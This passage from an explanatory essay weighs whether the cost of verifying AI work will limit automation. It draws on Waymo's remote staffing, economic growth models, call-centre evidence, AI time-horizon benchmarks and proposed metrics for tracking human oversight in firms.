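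With this arrangement, people review only the decisions that the software refers to them, so they don't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Those people can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after someone on the remote team gave it incorrect information.

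The 4.4% also leaves out a lot of labour. Waymo employs professional drivers to validate its technology, and its fleet needs mechanics, cleaners, electricians and security guards. If there were one such worker for every car, each working 40 hours a week, they would work ten times as many hours as the remote team. Apart from the test drivers, these workers don't check the AI's decisions, so their jobs depend on how good robots become at cleaning and repairing cars, not on the cost of simulating traffic.

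Work that people keep doing can also move to other countries. About half of Waymo's remote team is in the Philippines, although only staff in the United States handle the most complex cases, such as collisions. In China, regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, partly for safety and partly because putting millions of taxi drivers out of work was a political risk. That rule set the verification share at about a third, and cheaper simulation would not have lowered it. China has since loosened the rule.

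*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo's fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars by October 2026. A new count of the remote team would show whether v is still falling, but Waymo treats its exact ratio of staff to cars as a trade secret. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene.

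### When one task holds up the rest

The 1/v limit also applies to a whole economy if every product needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. If AI makes a share s of all work free, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Automating 2% of the work can raise output by about 2%, automating half can double it, and automating 90% can raise it tenfold. Going from 90% to 99% can raise it another tenfold, so most of the gain comes at the end.

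Economists call tasks that slow down the rest "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices at enormous speed while people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. Checking could be one of the last weak links to be removed.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, look for the same pattern in American economic history. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers'. Automation raises output mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. According to the summary in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they attribute around half of past economic growth to automation.

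Forecasts of growth from AI vary with how fast automation spreads. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes one in which AI adds only 4% to output by 2040 and any explosion in growth may not show up until the next century. In the fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. The model can be used to show why a few unautomated tasks would slow growth, but how long those tasks stay unautomated is an assumption. The argument about simulation is meant to justify that assumption.

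In a weak-link economy, people could benefit from being the bottleneck. If every product still needed a tenth of its former labour, the economy could employ everyone and make ten times as much. Individual industries would still shrink, as the elasticity formula implies, but customers who saved money on price lists or taxi rides would spend it on something else that also needed checking. A former taxi driver might not be able to do that checking. Pay would be highest for people with skills that few others could learn.

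### What a skill is worth if computing can replace it

The weak link lasts only until computers can do that task too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what happens if computing can do everything people do, at a price. For each kind of work in the model,

work done = human labour + computing ÷ α,

where α is the amount of computing that replaces one unit of human labour. Premise 3 amounts to saying that α is very large for checking. Restrepo assumes only that it is finite for every kind of work, and that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

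Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can't keep growing unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Possible examples are producing energy, delivering goods and making decisions. Supplementary work is everything the economy can grow without, which might include crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges. Restrepo proves that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them, so only supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

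This seems to contradict the principle of comparative advantage, on which Susskind based the argument that some work would be left for people. The principle says that people should do the work where their disadvantage to machines is smallest, even if machines are better at everything. An invented example shows what goes wrong as computing grows. Suppose each product needs one design and one check. In a day, a unit of computing can make 100 designs or 2 checks, and a person can make one design or one check. If there are ten people, they should do the checking, because computing gives up 50 designs for each check and a person gives up only one.

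| Units of computing | Products per day | Share of checks done by people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 29 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 1,971 | 0.5% |

With a tenth of a unit of computing, the people check everything. Beyond that, extra designs are useless without extra checks, so it is worth using computing for checking even though it is bad at it. The ten people still have work. Each of their checks frees half a unit of computing, enough to make about 0.98 of a product, so they earn that much per check. When computing grows from 10 units to 1,000, output rises 67-fold but their earnings stay the same.

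Restrepo's general result has the same form. For people who compete with AI in bottleneck work, the wage is

A × α,

where A is the value of what an extra unit of computing produces, and α is taken from the most computing-intensive task their skill covers. People in supplementary work earn less than this, because otherwise it would pay to automate the work. So expensive simulation does support a checker's pay. In the supermarket, where the manager's check is worth $151 before its cost, the chain would pay up to that amount while the rival simulation costs $400. If the simulation cost $50, the chain would pay the manager no more than $20.

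Workers' total pay holds up better than the manager's would. Since everything else in this economy also takes computing, cheaper computing lowers the cost of what wages buy. Restrepo proves that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because if they did, workers could do better by setting up their own economy without AI. Restrepo acknowledges that this proof fails if workers need land or energy that the AI economy also uses. The proof also covers only total wages, so pay in any one profession could still fall.

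Labour's share of income still falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. If replacing one person takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, replacing eight billion people would take 8 × 10²⁶, far more than today's computers can perform. Computing would have to double about 26 times before labour's share fell to 1%, which would take half a century at one doubling every two years. Labour's share would fall sooner if AI can replace people with much less computing than a brain seems to use.

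How suddenly automation affects workers depends on what is holding it back. If computing is scarce, as the argument about simulation assumes, tasks are automated one at a time, starting with those that need the least computing, and wages adjust gradually. If nobody yet knows how to automate a task, it may be automated as soon as someone works out how, and pay for a skill drops suddenly when the last task that relies on it is automated. Predicting shoppers was limited more by information than by computing, so a pricing manager may face the sudden kind of change, perhaps when a competitor starts selling good enough shopping data.

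Restrepo's paper raises only as an "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Fortune (2026) makes this sound firmer, reporting that Restrepo argues most human work won't be automated for that reason. The paper also gives little reason to think that checking important things will remain human work. If safe medicines and reliable power stations are essential for growth, checking them is bottleneck work, which computers will eventually do at almost any cost.

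Catalini and colleagues reply that people "will indeed be missed" because the true bottleneck is the cost of human verification. They and Restrepo disagree about α. Restrepo's result covers checking only if computers can do it with a finite amount of computing, whereas Catalini and colleagues assume that AI can't adequately check AI. If they are right, output in the example with ten people would stay at 10 products a day however much computing the economy had.

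### Permanent work, delay and pay

Expensive simulation alone does not support the strongest of the three readings of "automation has a limit", that some work will never be automated. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends the model to physical work and separates two cases. If computing stops growing, a large but finite α can be enough to keep people at work. If computing grows without limit, people keep essential work only if at least one essential task has an infinite α, meaning no amount of computing can do it.

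The same reasoning applies to checking. Its cost under Premise 3 is high but finite, so it can limit automation permanently only if computing stops growing or α grows along with computing. α might grow this way if supermarkets all use ever more capable pricing systems, for example. Restrepo's model rules this out by assuming that α settles at a fixed value.

A long delay fits the models much better. Because of weak links, a small amount of unautomated checking could hold back the whole economy, and in Restrepo's model firms have a reason to automate the most computing-intensive checks last. The models partly support the third reading, a floor under wages. Pay stays above zero and is linked to the price of computing, but a checker whose skill takes little computing to replace could still earn very little. Susskind similarly argues that comparative advantage implies people will have something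 to do, but not that they can live on the pay.

Susskind's other two limits don't depend on checking, so they would remain even if simulation were perfect and free. The first is that some customers care how a thing was made as well as how good it is. For example, people still prefer to watch people play chess, although computers have been far better at it for years. The second is that some people believe a human should pass sentence in court, however good a machine's record is.

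Restrepo is more doubtful about such preferences and assumes that enough computing can make up for the lack of a human touch. Few parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked empathy. Susskind accepts that people may set aside their tastes when AI gets much better results. Moral objections are more durable if they don't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they explain their verdicts better may change their mind once an AI explains them better, but someone who thinks only a human may judge another human has no reason to.

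### Call centres so far

Customer service is one of the first large occupations in which AI does much of the work. Little of that work needs paid checking, because callers can tell whether they got an answer. If costly verification were what kept people employed, customer service should lose jobs first.

IKEA's experience supports the view that demand for other services can replace work lost to automation, though not every company has a second service to sell. Reuters reported in June 2023 that Billie, a chatbot run by IKEA's largest store owner, Ingka, had handled 47% of customers' queries to its call centres over two years. Ingka had also trained 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design advisers since 2021, and sales through its remote design service came to €1.3 billion in the 2022 financial year. The staff kept their jobs by selling something new, not by checking the chatbot's answers,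 so the case isn't evidence about verification.

One firm's chatbot is also a poor guide to the whole industry. If every call centre handed over 47% of its work to chatbots and demand for calls didn't change, nearly half the jobs would disappear. The loss could be smaller, because the queries chatbots can't handle probably take people the longest, and because customers may ask more questions once answers come faster.

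Jobs may also disappear far from the customers they serve. The Philippine outsourcing industry employs well over a million people and does much of its work for companies in richer countries. A chatbot that answers callers in Chicago could therefore replace a worker in Manila.

In a 2025 study of US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work at the same firms. Employment of older workers in the exposed occupations held steady or grew. This would happen if firms kept experienced people to check AI's work and hired fewer beginners, who would normally have become the next generation of checkers. But firms may also value older staff for their contacts or knowledge of the business, and the data don't record who checks AI's work.

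### Whether the change could be sudden

The models don't specify how fast this could happen. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a lecture at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, and expects future jobs to be radically different. But before an invention affects the economy, people have to turn it into products, and firms have to learn to use them. Narayanan's research group studies what affects deployment besides an AI's capability. Verification would be one such factor, since developers can't determine in a laboratory whether a system will work in each hospital or supermarket.

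People who expect faster automation think economists overestimate these obstacles. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to Jones, not Narayanan, but the dispute is much the same. It predicts economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than twice the rate in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. If AI can also build products and reorganise firms, the steps that slowed earlier technologies could take much less time.

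Waymo's history partly supports each side. The company opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and six years later it operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, so most of the country's taxi drivers don't yet compete with driverless cars. Waymo spent much of that time building cars and testing them in one city after another. An AI that does office work needs no new vehicles, and once a company is satisfied that the software works in one office, it can install it in a thousand others the same week.

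## How the argument can be tested

If people are still checking price lists in 2036, the cost of simulation will be only one possible reason. AI may still be bad at pricing, firms may be slow to change how they work, the law may require a human signature, or customers may want a person involved. Some human work would remain under any of these explanations, so counting the remaining jobs can't show which is right. But each explanation implies that a different change would end the work.

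| What keeps people in the work | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Simulation costs too much | A cheaper simulation of equal quality |
| AI can't do the work yet | A more capable model, with the same checks |
| Firms adopt AI slowly | Time, with the same model and the same checks |
| The law requires a person | A change in the law |
| Customers prefer a person | A change in taste, or a large enough discount |

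### What the rivals already explain

Much of the evidence about AI's abilities is reported as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a given probability. In early 2025, the best models had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on software tasks. Epoch AI gave three reasons why people were then still writing their own emails, even though most emails take less than an hour.

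One reason was that time horizons in software are a poor guide to other work. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes each, models succeeded a little over 40% of the time and people about 73%. A program can score those tasks, so the models fell short because they lacked ability. Another reason was that real tasks come in bundles. To answer an email about a job, an AI has to know whether the recipient wants the job and when they are free.

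The remaining reason, reliability, is closer to the argument about checking. In METR's early data, a model's success rate fell with the length of the task roughly as

odds of success = 50% horizon ÷ length of task.

A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time (odds of 4 to 1) on 15-minute tasks and 99% of the time on tasks of about 36 seconds. In the supermarket example, the manager's check stopped being worthwhile once the AI was right about 96% of the time (odds of 24 to 1). By this formula, early 2025 models were that reliable only on tasks of up to two and a half minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the latest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour horizon would raise the limit to about an hour and 40 minutes, with no change in the price of simulation.

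The formula is rough, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Splitting work into shorter pieces within that range would barely improve AI's reliability.

The effects of slow adoption are harder to distinguish from those of costly checking. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because products and organisations change slowly. They also expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs. If many people end up checking AI's work, that would therefore fit their view and the argument about simulation equally well.

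Sometimes adoption is slow because there is no trustworthy check of how well a system works. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals already used, and found that it missed about two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A hospital that had waited for such a study would have looked slow to adopt the system, even though it was waiting for a reason.

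### Occupations with slow feedback

If checking holds automation back, then among tasks that AI does equally well, firms should have automated less where results take longer to arrive. To test this, researchers would need to record how much of each task firms have given to AI, how long they wait to learn whether it went well, and how good AI is at it. If the wait made no difference, that would count against the argument.

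The comparison has to hold the AI's ability constant because slow feedback also makes AI worse by giving it fewer training signals. Otherwise, researchers could conclude that a firm hasn't automated a job because it can't check the AI's work, when the actual reason is that the AI can't do the job.

GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, could supply some of the ability scores. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compare the AI's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. Forty-four occupations are too few to separate the effect of waiting from the effects of law, taste and management, so researchers would do better to compare individual tasks.

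Comparing two tasks inside one firm would be a better test still. Suppose the supermarket chain needs text for online adverts and for a printed catalogue. It learns within hours which adverts people clicked on, but takes months to learn whether the catalogue sold anything. Suppose also that AI writes both equally well, no law requires a human author, and readers don't know who wrote the text. The same managers decide on both, so slow adoption should delay them equally. If the chain automates the adverts but keeps people on the catalogue for years, the difficulty of checking the catalogue text is a good explanation. If AI takes over both in the same month, either checking wasn't the obstacle or the chain is printing the catalogue without checking it.

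No one appears to have published a comparison like this that holds ability constant. Even a clear result would not show why the slow checks are expensive. The chain might lack the computing power to simulate its catalogue readers, or it might know too little about them.

### The price of the same check each year

Testing whether computing is the obstacle requires tracking prices. Each year, the chain could ask suppliers for their lowest price for a simulation that catches 95% of bad batches and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones, then compare it with the price of the cheapest human check that does equally well under the decision rule. The quality has to stay fixed from year to year, because otherwise the price could fall just because the simulation got worse. The simulation's price should include the cost of any real-world data needed to keep it accurate.

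One series of prices wouldn't be enough. If the price stayed at $400, computing might have stopped getting cheaper, or the market might have become harder to simulate. The chain could tell which by also pricing a frozen version of the question, with the shoppers and competitors of 2026. The results might look like this:

| Price of simulating one batch | 2026 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| The market as it was in 2026 | $400 | $100 |
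| The market as it is now | $400 | $390 |

In this invented case, computing costs a quarter of what it did, but competitors' pricing systems have offset nearly all of the saving. If that continued, the limit could last. If the figure in the second row also fell to $100, expensive simulation would only have delayed automation, and the delay would be nearly over. If no supplier could reach 95% at any price, the obstacle would be missing information, and premise 3 would be wrong about this task.

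Medicine would be a good field for measuring what simulation costs. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, discuss the common objection that AI may speed up drug discovery but not clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks. They start from this objection and ask what stands in the way of in-silico testing, which means simulating a drug's effects on a computer. Researchers could simulate drugs whose trials have finished but whose results the simulation's builders haven't seen, and record how often the simulation predicts the result correctly and what it costs. If simulation became cheap and accurate and regulators still required a trial, the law would be the reason people still did the work of running trials.

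### Practising on real customers

In a third comparison, a company would train two copies of the same model, spending the same amount on each, one with simulated customers and the other with real ones. Both would then serve new customers who don't know which copy they have. If the argument is right, the copy trained with real customers will do better. If the other copy did just as well, simulated feedback would be good enough for its price, whatever its flaws.

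If a simulated customer conversation costs 10 cents and a real one costs $5 in refunds and lost goodwill, $1 million would let an AI practice on ten million simulated conversations or 200,000 real ones. Simulated customers differ from real ones in known ways, but fifty times as much practice might make up for that.

The company should repeat the comparison with larger budgets. At some point, more simulated practice may only teach the model the simulation's mistakes, and the copy trained on real outcomes will then perform better. A third copy should split its budget between simulated practice and real customers, as a sensible developer probably would. If it performed best while spending 1% of its budget on real customers, real outcomes would be necessary, but only in small amounts.

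The final trial would need only about 4,000 customers for each model to tell a success rate of 64% from one of 67%. A model that learned from customers' ratings may have learned to please them, so the company should also compare returns and repeat purchases after a few months.

Existing studies test only parts of the argument. Alibaba's *Cowork-Gym* showed that practice in simulated offices raises AI's scores on other benchmarks, but it didn't compare this with practice in real offices at the same cost. That comparison would also be stronger evidence about how good AI becomes than about who checks its work.

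### Fewer checks and steady errors

The most direct evidence about jobs would come from AI systems already in use. If people check a shrinking share of the output and customers receive no more errors than before, the work doesn't depend on human checking, contrary to the argument. If firms cut the checks, see errors rise and have to bring the checkers back, that supports the argument.

Suppose a company uses AI to write 100,000 insurance letters a month. In 2026, the AI gets 5% of them wrong, and a person checks every letter and catches 80% of the errors. By 2028, the company checks 90% fewer letters. The AI may have improved, or the company may have cut the checks even though the AI was no better.

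| Per 100,000 letters | 2026 | 2028, better AI | 2028, same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters the AI gets wrong | 5,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| Letters a person checks | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors the checkers find | 4,000 | 88 | 400 |
| Errors that reach customers | 1,000 | 1,012 | 4,600 |

The number of errors found falls by at least 90% in both versions, and labour costs fall by the same amount in each. But in the last column, more than four times as many wrong letters go out as before. A manager who looked only at errors found and labour costs could therefore mistake unverified deployment for successful automation.

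Counting complaints would show the difference between the two AIs if customers noticed errors quickly. If one in four affected customers complained within a month, the company would get about 250 complaints with the better AI and 1,150 with the old one. But a letter that misstates what a policy covers may do no harm until the customer's house burns down, and by then the company may have replaced the AI.

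A random audit works sooner. The company would pick 500 letters it has already sent and have people check them without telling them which ones are suspect. Even if they also miss a fifth of the errors, they would find about 4 in the middle version and 18 in the last. The audit has to cover the same mix of letters each year, because a company could also keep its error rate steady by giving the AI only easy cases.

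Researchers could start with robotaxis, by comparing Waymo's remote staffing with the crashes it reports to regulators.

GDPval gives a rough first estimate for office work. Professionals took almost seven hours on average to do a task, and graders took almost two hours to review an answer, so the verification share is about 27%. The best model when GDPval launched, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's answer 47.6% of the time. If a reviewer accepted those answers and did the other tasks by hand, people would still have needed 79% of their original hours, 27% for reviewing and 52% for redoing. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, which lowers the total to 56%.

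All of that improvement came from redoing fewer tasks. Even a model that always matched the professional would not reduce the 27% as long as someone reviewed every answer. Nobody has shown whether firms can safely reduce it.

### Checkable and open-ended work

A final test compares how quickly AI improves on tasks a computer can score and on open-ended ones, such as choosing a research direction. If a shortage of ways to check AI's work limits what it can learn, models should keep improving faster on the tasks a computer can score. If AI just can't do the open-ended work yet, its performance there should catch up as models get better. That would count against the argument, at least as it applies to training.

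Progress on checkable tasks is very fast. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that METR's doubling times change by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long people take. The horizons themselves are less certain. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could really be anything from 17 to 92 hours. Faisal notes that most of the human times in METR's new set of tasks are estimates. Measuring them takes a lot of specialists' time. For example, having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of work.

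METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI that its own researchers could use, and had staff score the designs. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of them useful. Faisal adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had scored "clearly below the bar".

Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their experiment, AI agents did open-ended research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. The researchers plan to repeat the experiment regularly with newer models.

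The two groups agree that models are worse at open-ended work, but they disagree about the trend. METR's scores show models catching up with a fixed standard, while Kapoor and colleagues believe the gap is growing. Neither group has enough data to settle the disagreement, because METR has only a few open-ended tasks and a single round of rejected papers can't show whether the gap is growing.

They could also both be right, depending on how the gap is measured. Suppose the 50% horizon rises from 1 hour to 40 on checkable tasks and from 10 minutes to 3 hours on open-ended ones. The checkable horizon would go from 6 times the open-ended one to about 13 times, so the gap in horizons would grow. But on tasks that take an hour, success rates under Epoch AI's formula would rise from 50% to 98% for checkable work and from 14% to 75% for open-ended work, so the gap in success rates would shrink from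 36 percentage points to 23. An employer with hour-long tasks would care about the gap in success rates.

Data from inside AI companies seem to favour Kapoor and colleagues. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark horizons with how AI did on work that employees at OpenAI and Google gave it. At an 80% success rate, the horizon for real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, according to Faisal's account of the post. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. The gap had roughly tripled since June.

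Naam didn't have METR horizons for the same systems, so he estimated them from an index of other benchmarks. He acknowledges that the index may not be ideal and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, for example, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. That means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, which by the same formula would make the horizon four times shorter. This could explain part of a 33-fold gap, but not most of it.

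Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways that have little to do with checking. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved checking on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A computer can check whether inference code is fast and gives the right output, so the agents should have done well on those coding tasks if verifiability were all that mattered.

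Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But laboratories have also deliberately targeted those fields, so we can't tell from this pattern whether progress sped up because answers are easy to check or because laboratories put more effort in.

Work that people judge isn't always hard for AI, either. GDPval scores rose from 47.6% to 70.9% in less than three months, and human experts graded the work. Scores were much lower on the Remote Labor Index, another benchmark from that autumn. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including architectural drawings, animations and games, and had people decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI's version. The best agent at launch succeeded at 2.5% of them.

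Both results are about a year old or more, so they are more useful as baselines than as descriptions of current models. People judged the work in both cases, so the grading method can't explain the difference. GDPval tasks came with instructions and files and took a professional about seven hours each, while the average freelance project took nearly 29 hours and often required several kinds of software. Length and variety may matter more than whether a computer can grade the result.

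The cleanest version of this test would have the same experts compare AI and human work blind, on checkable and open-ended tasks of the same length, and repeat the comparison with each new generation of models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took a step in this direction by estimating time horizons in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but it had to rely on less detailed data for many of them.

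### What firms could record

Most of these tests need figures that only firms have. The best template for collecting them is *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research and whether people still understand and control it. The paper defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A company could have plenty of people able to check the work and still have a large gap because it decides that checking costs too much.

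Several of the metrics would work just as well in a pricing department.

| Metric for an AI company | Version for the supermarket |
|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Hours spent checking the AI's prices |
| Looking back at how well oversight worked | Re-examining old batches for errors the checks missed |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Share of large price changes the AI decides |
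| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Changes the AI can make without approval |
| Capital's share of research spending | Computing's share of the pricing budget |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is enough. A fall in checking hours could fit either of the two versions of 2028, and only reviewing past work would show which. They rate that review as the metric that takes the most effort. Lists of permissions and records of how staff spend their time are among the easiest to start with.

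OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers write more code and run more experiments with AI agents, and that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A second post with the same title, from November 2026, adds sections on where researchers spend their time and on the use of agents relative to labour costs. According to Udinmwen, some researchers use up to $23,000 of agent computing a day. If a researcher who uses that much costs the company $4,000 a day, computing makes up 85% of the combined cost. These figures show how much computing the company uses alongside each person, but not how many of the results anyone checks.

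A company that publishes evidence voluntarily can choose what to withhold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but readers can't check the reasoning. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, given how fast Anthropic expects AI to speed up its own progress.

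A supermarket would be just as reluctant to tell competitors how it sets prices. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and publish only industry-wide totals. These would be enough to track checking hours and audited error rates from year to year without revealing how any one firm's system works.
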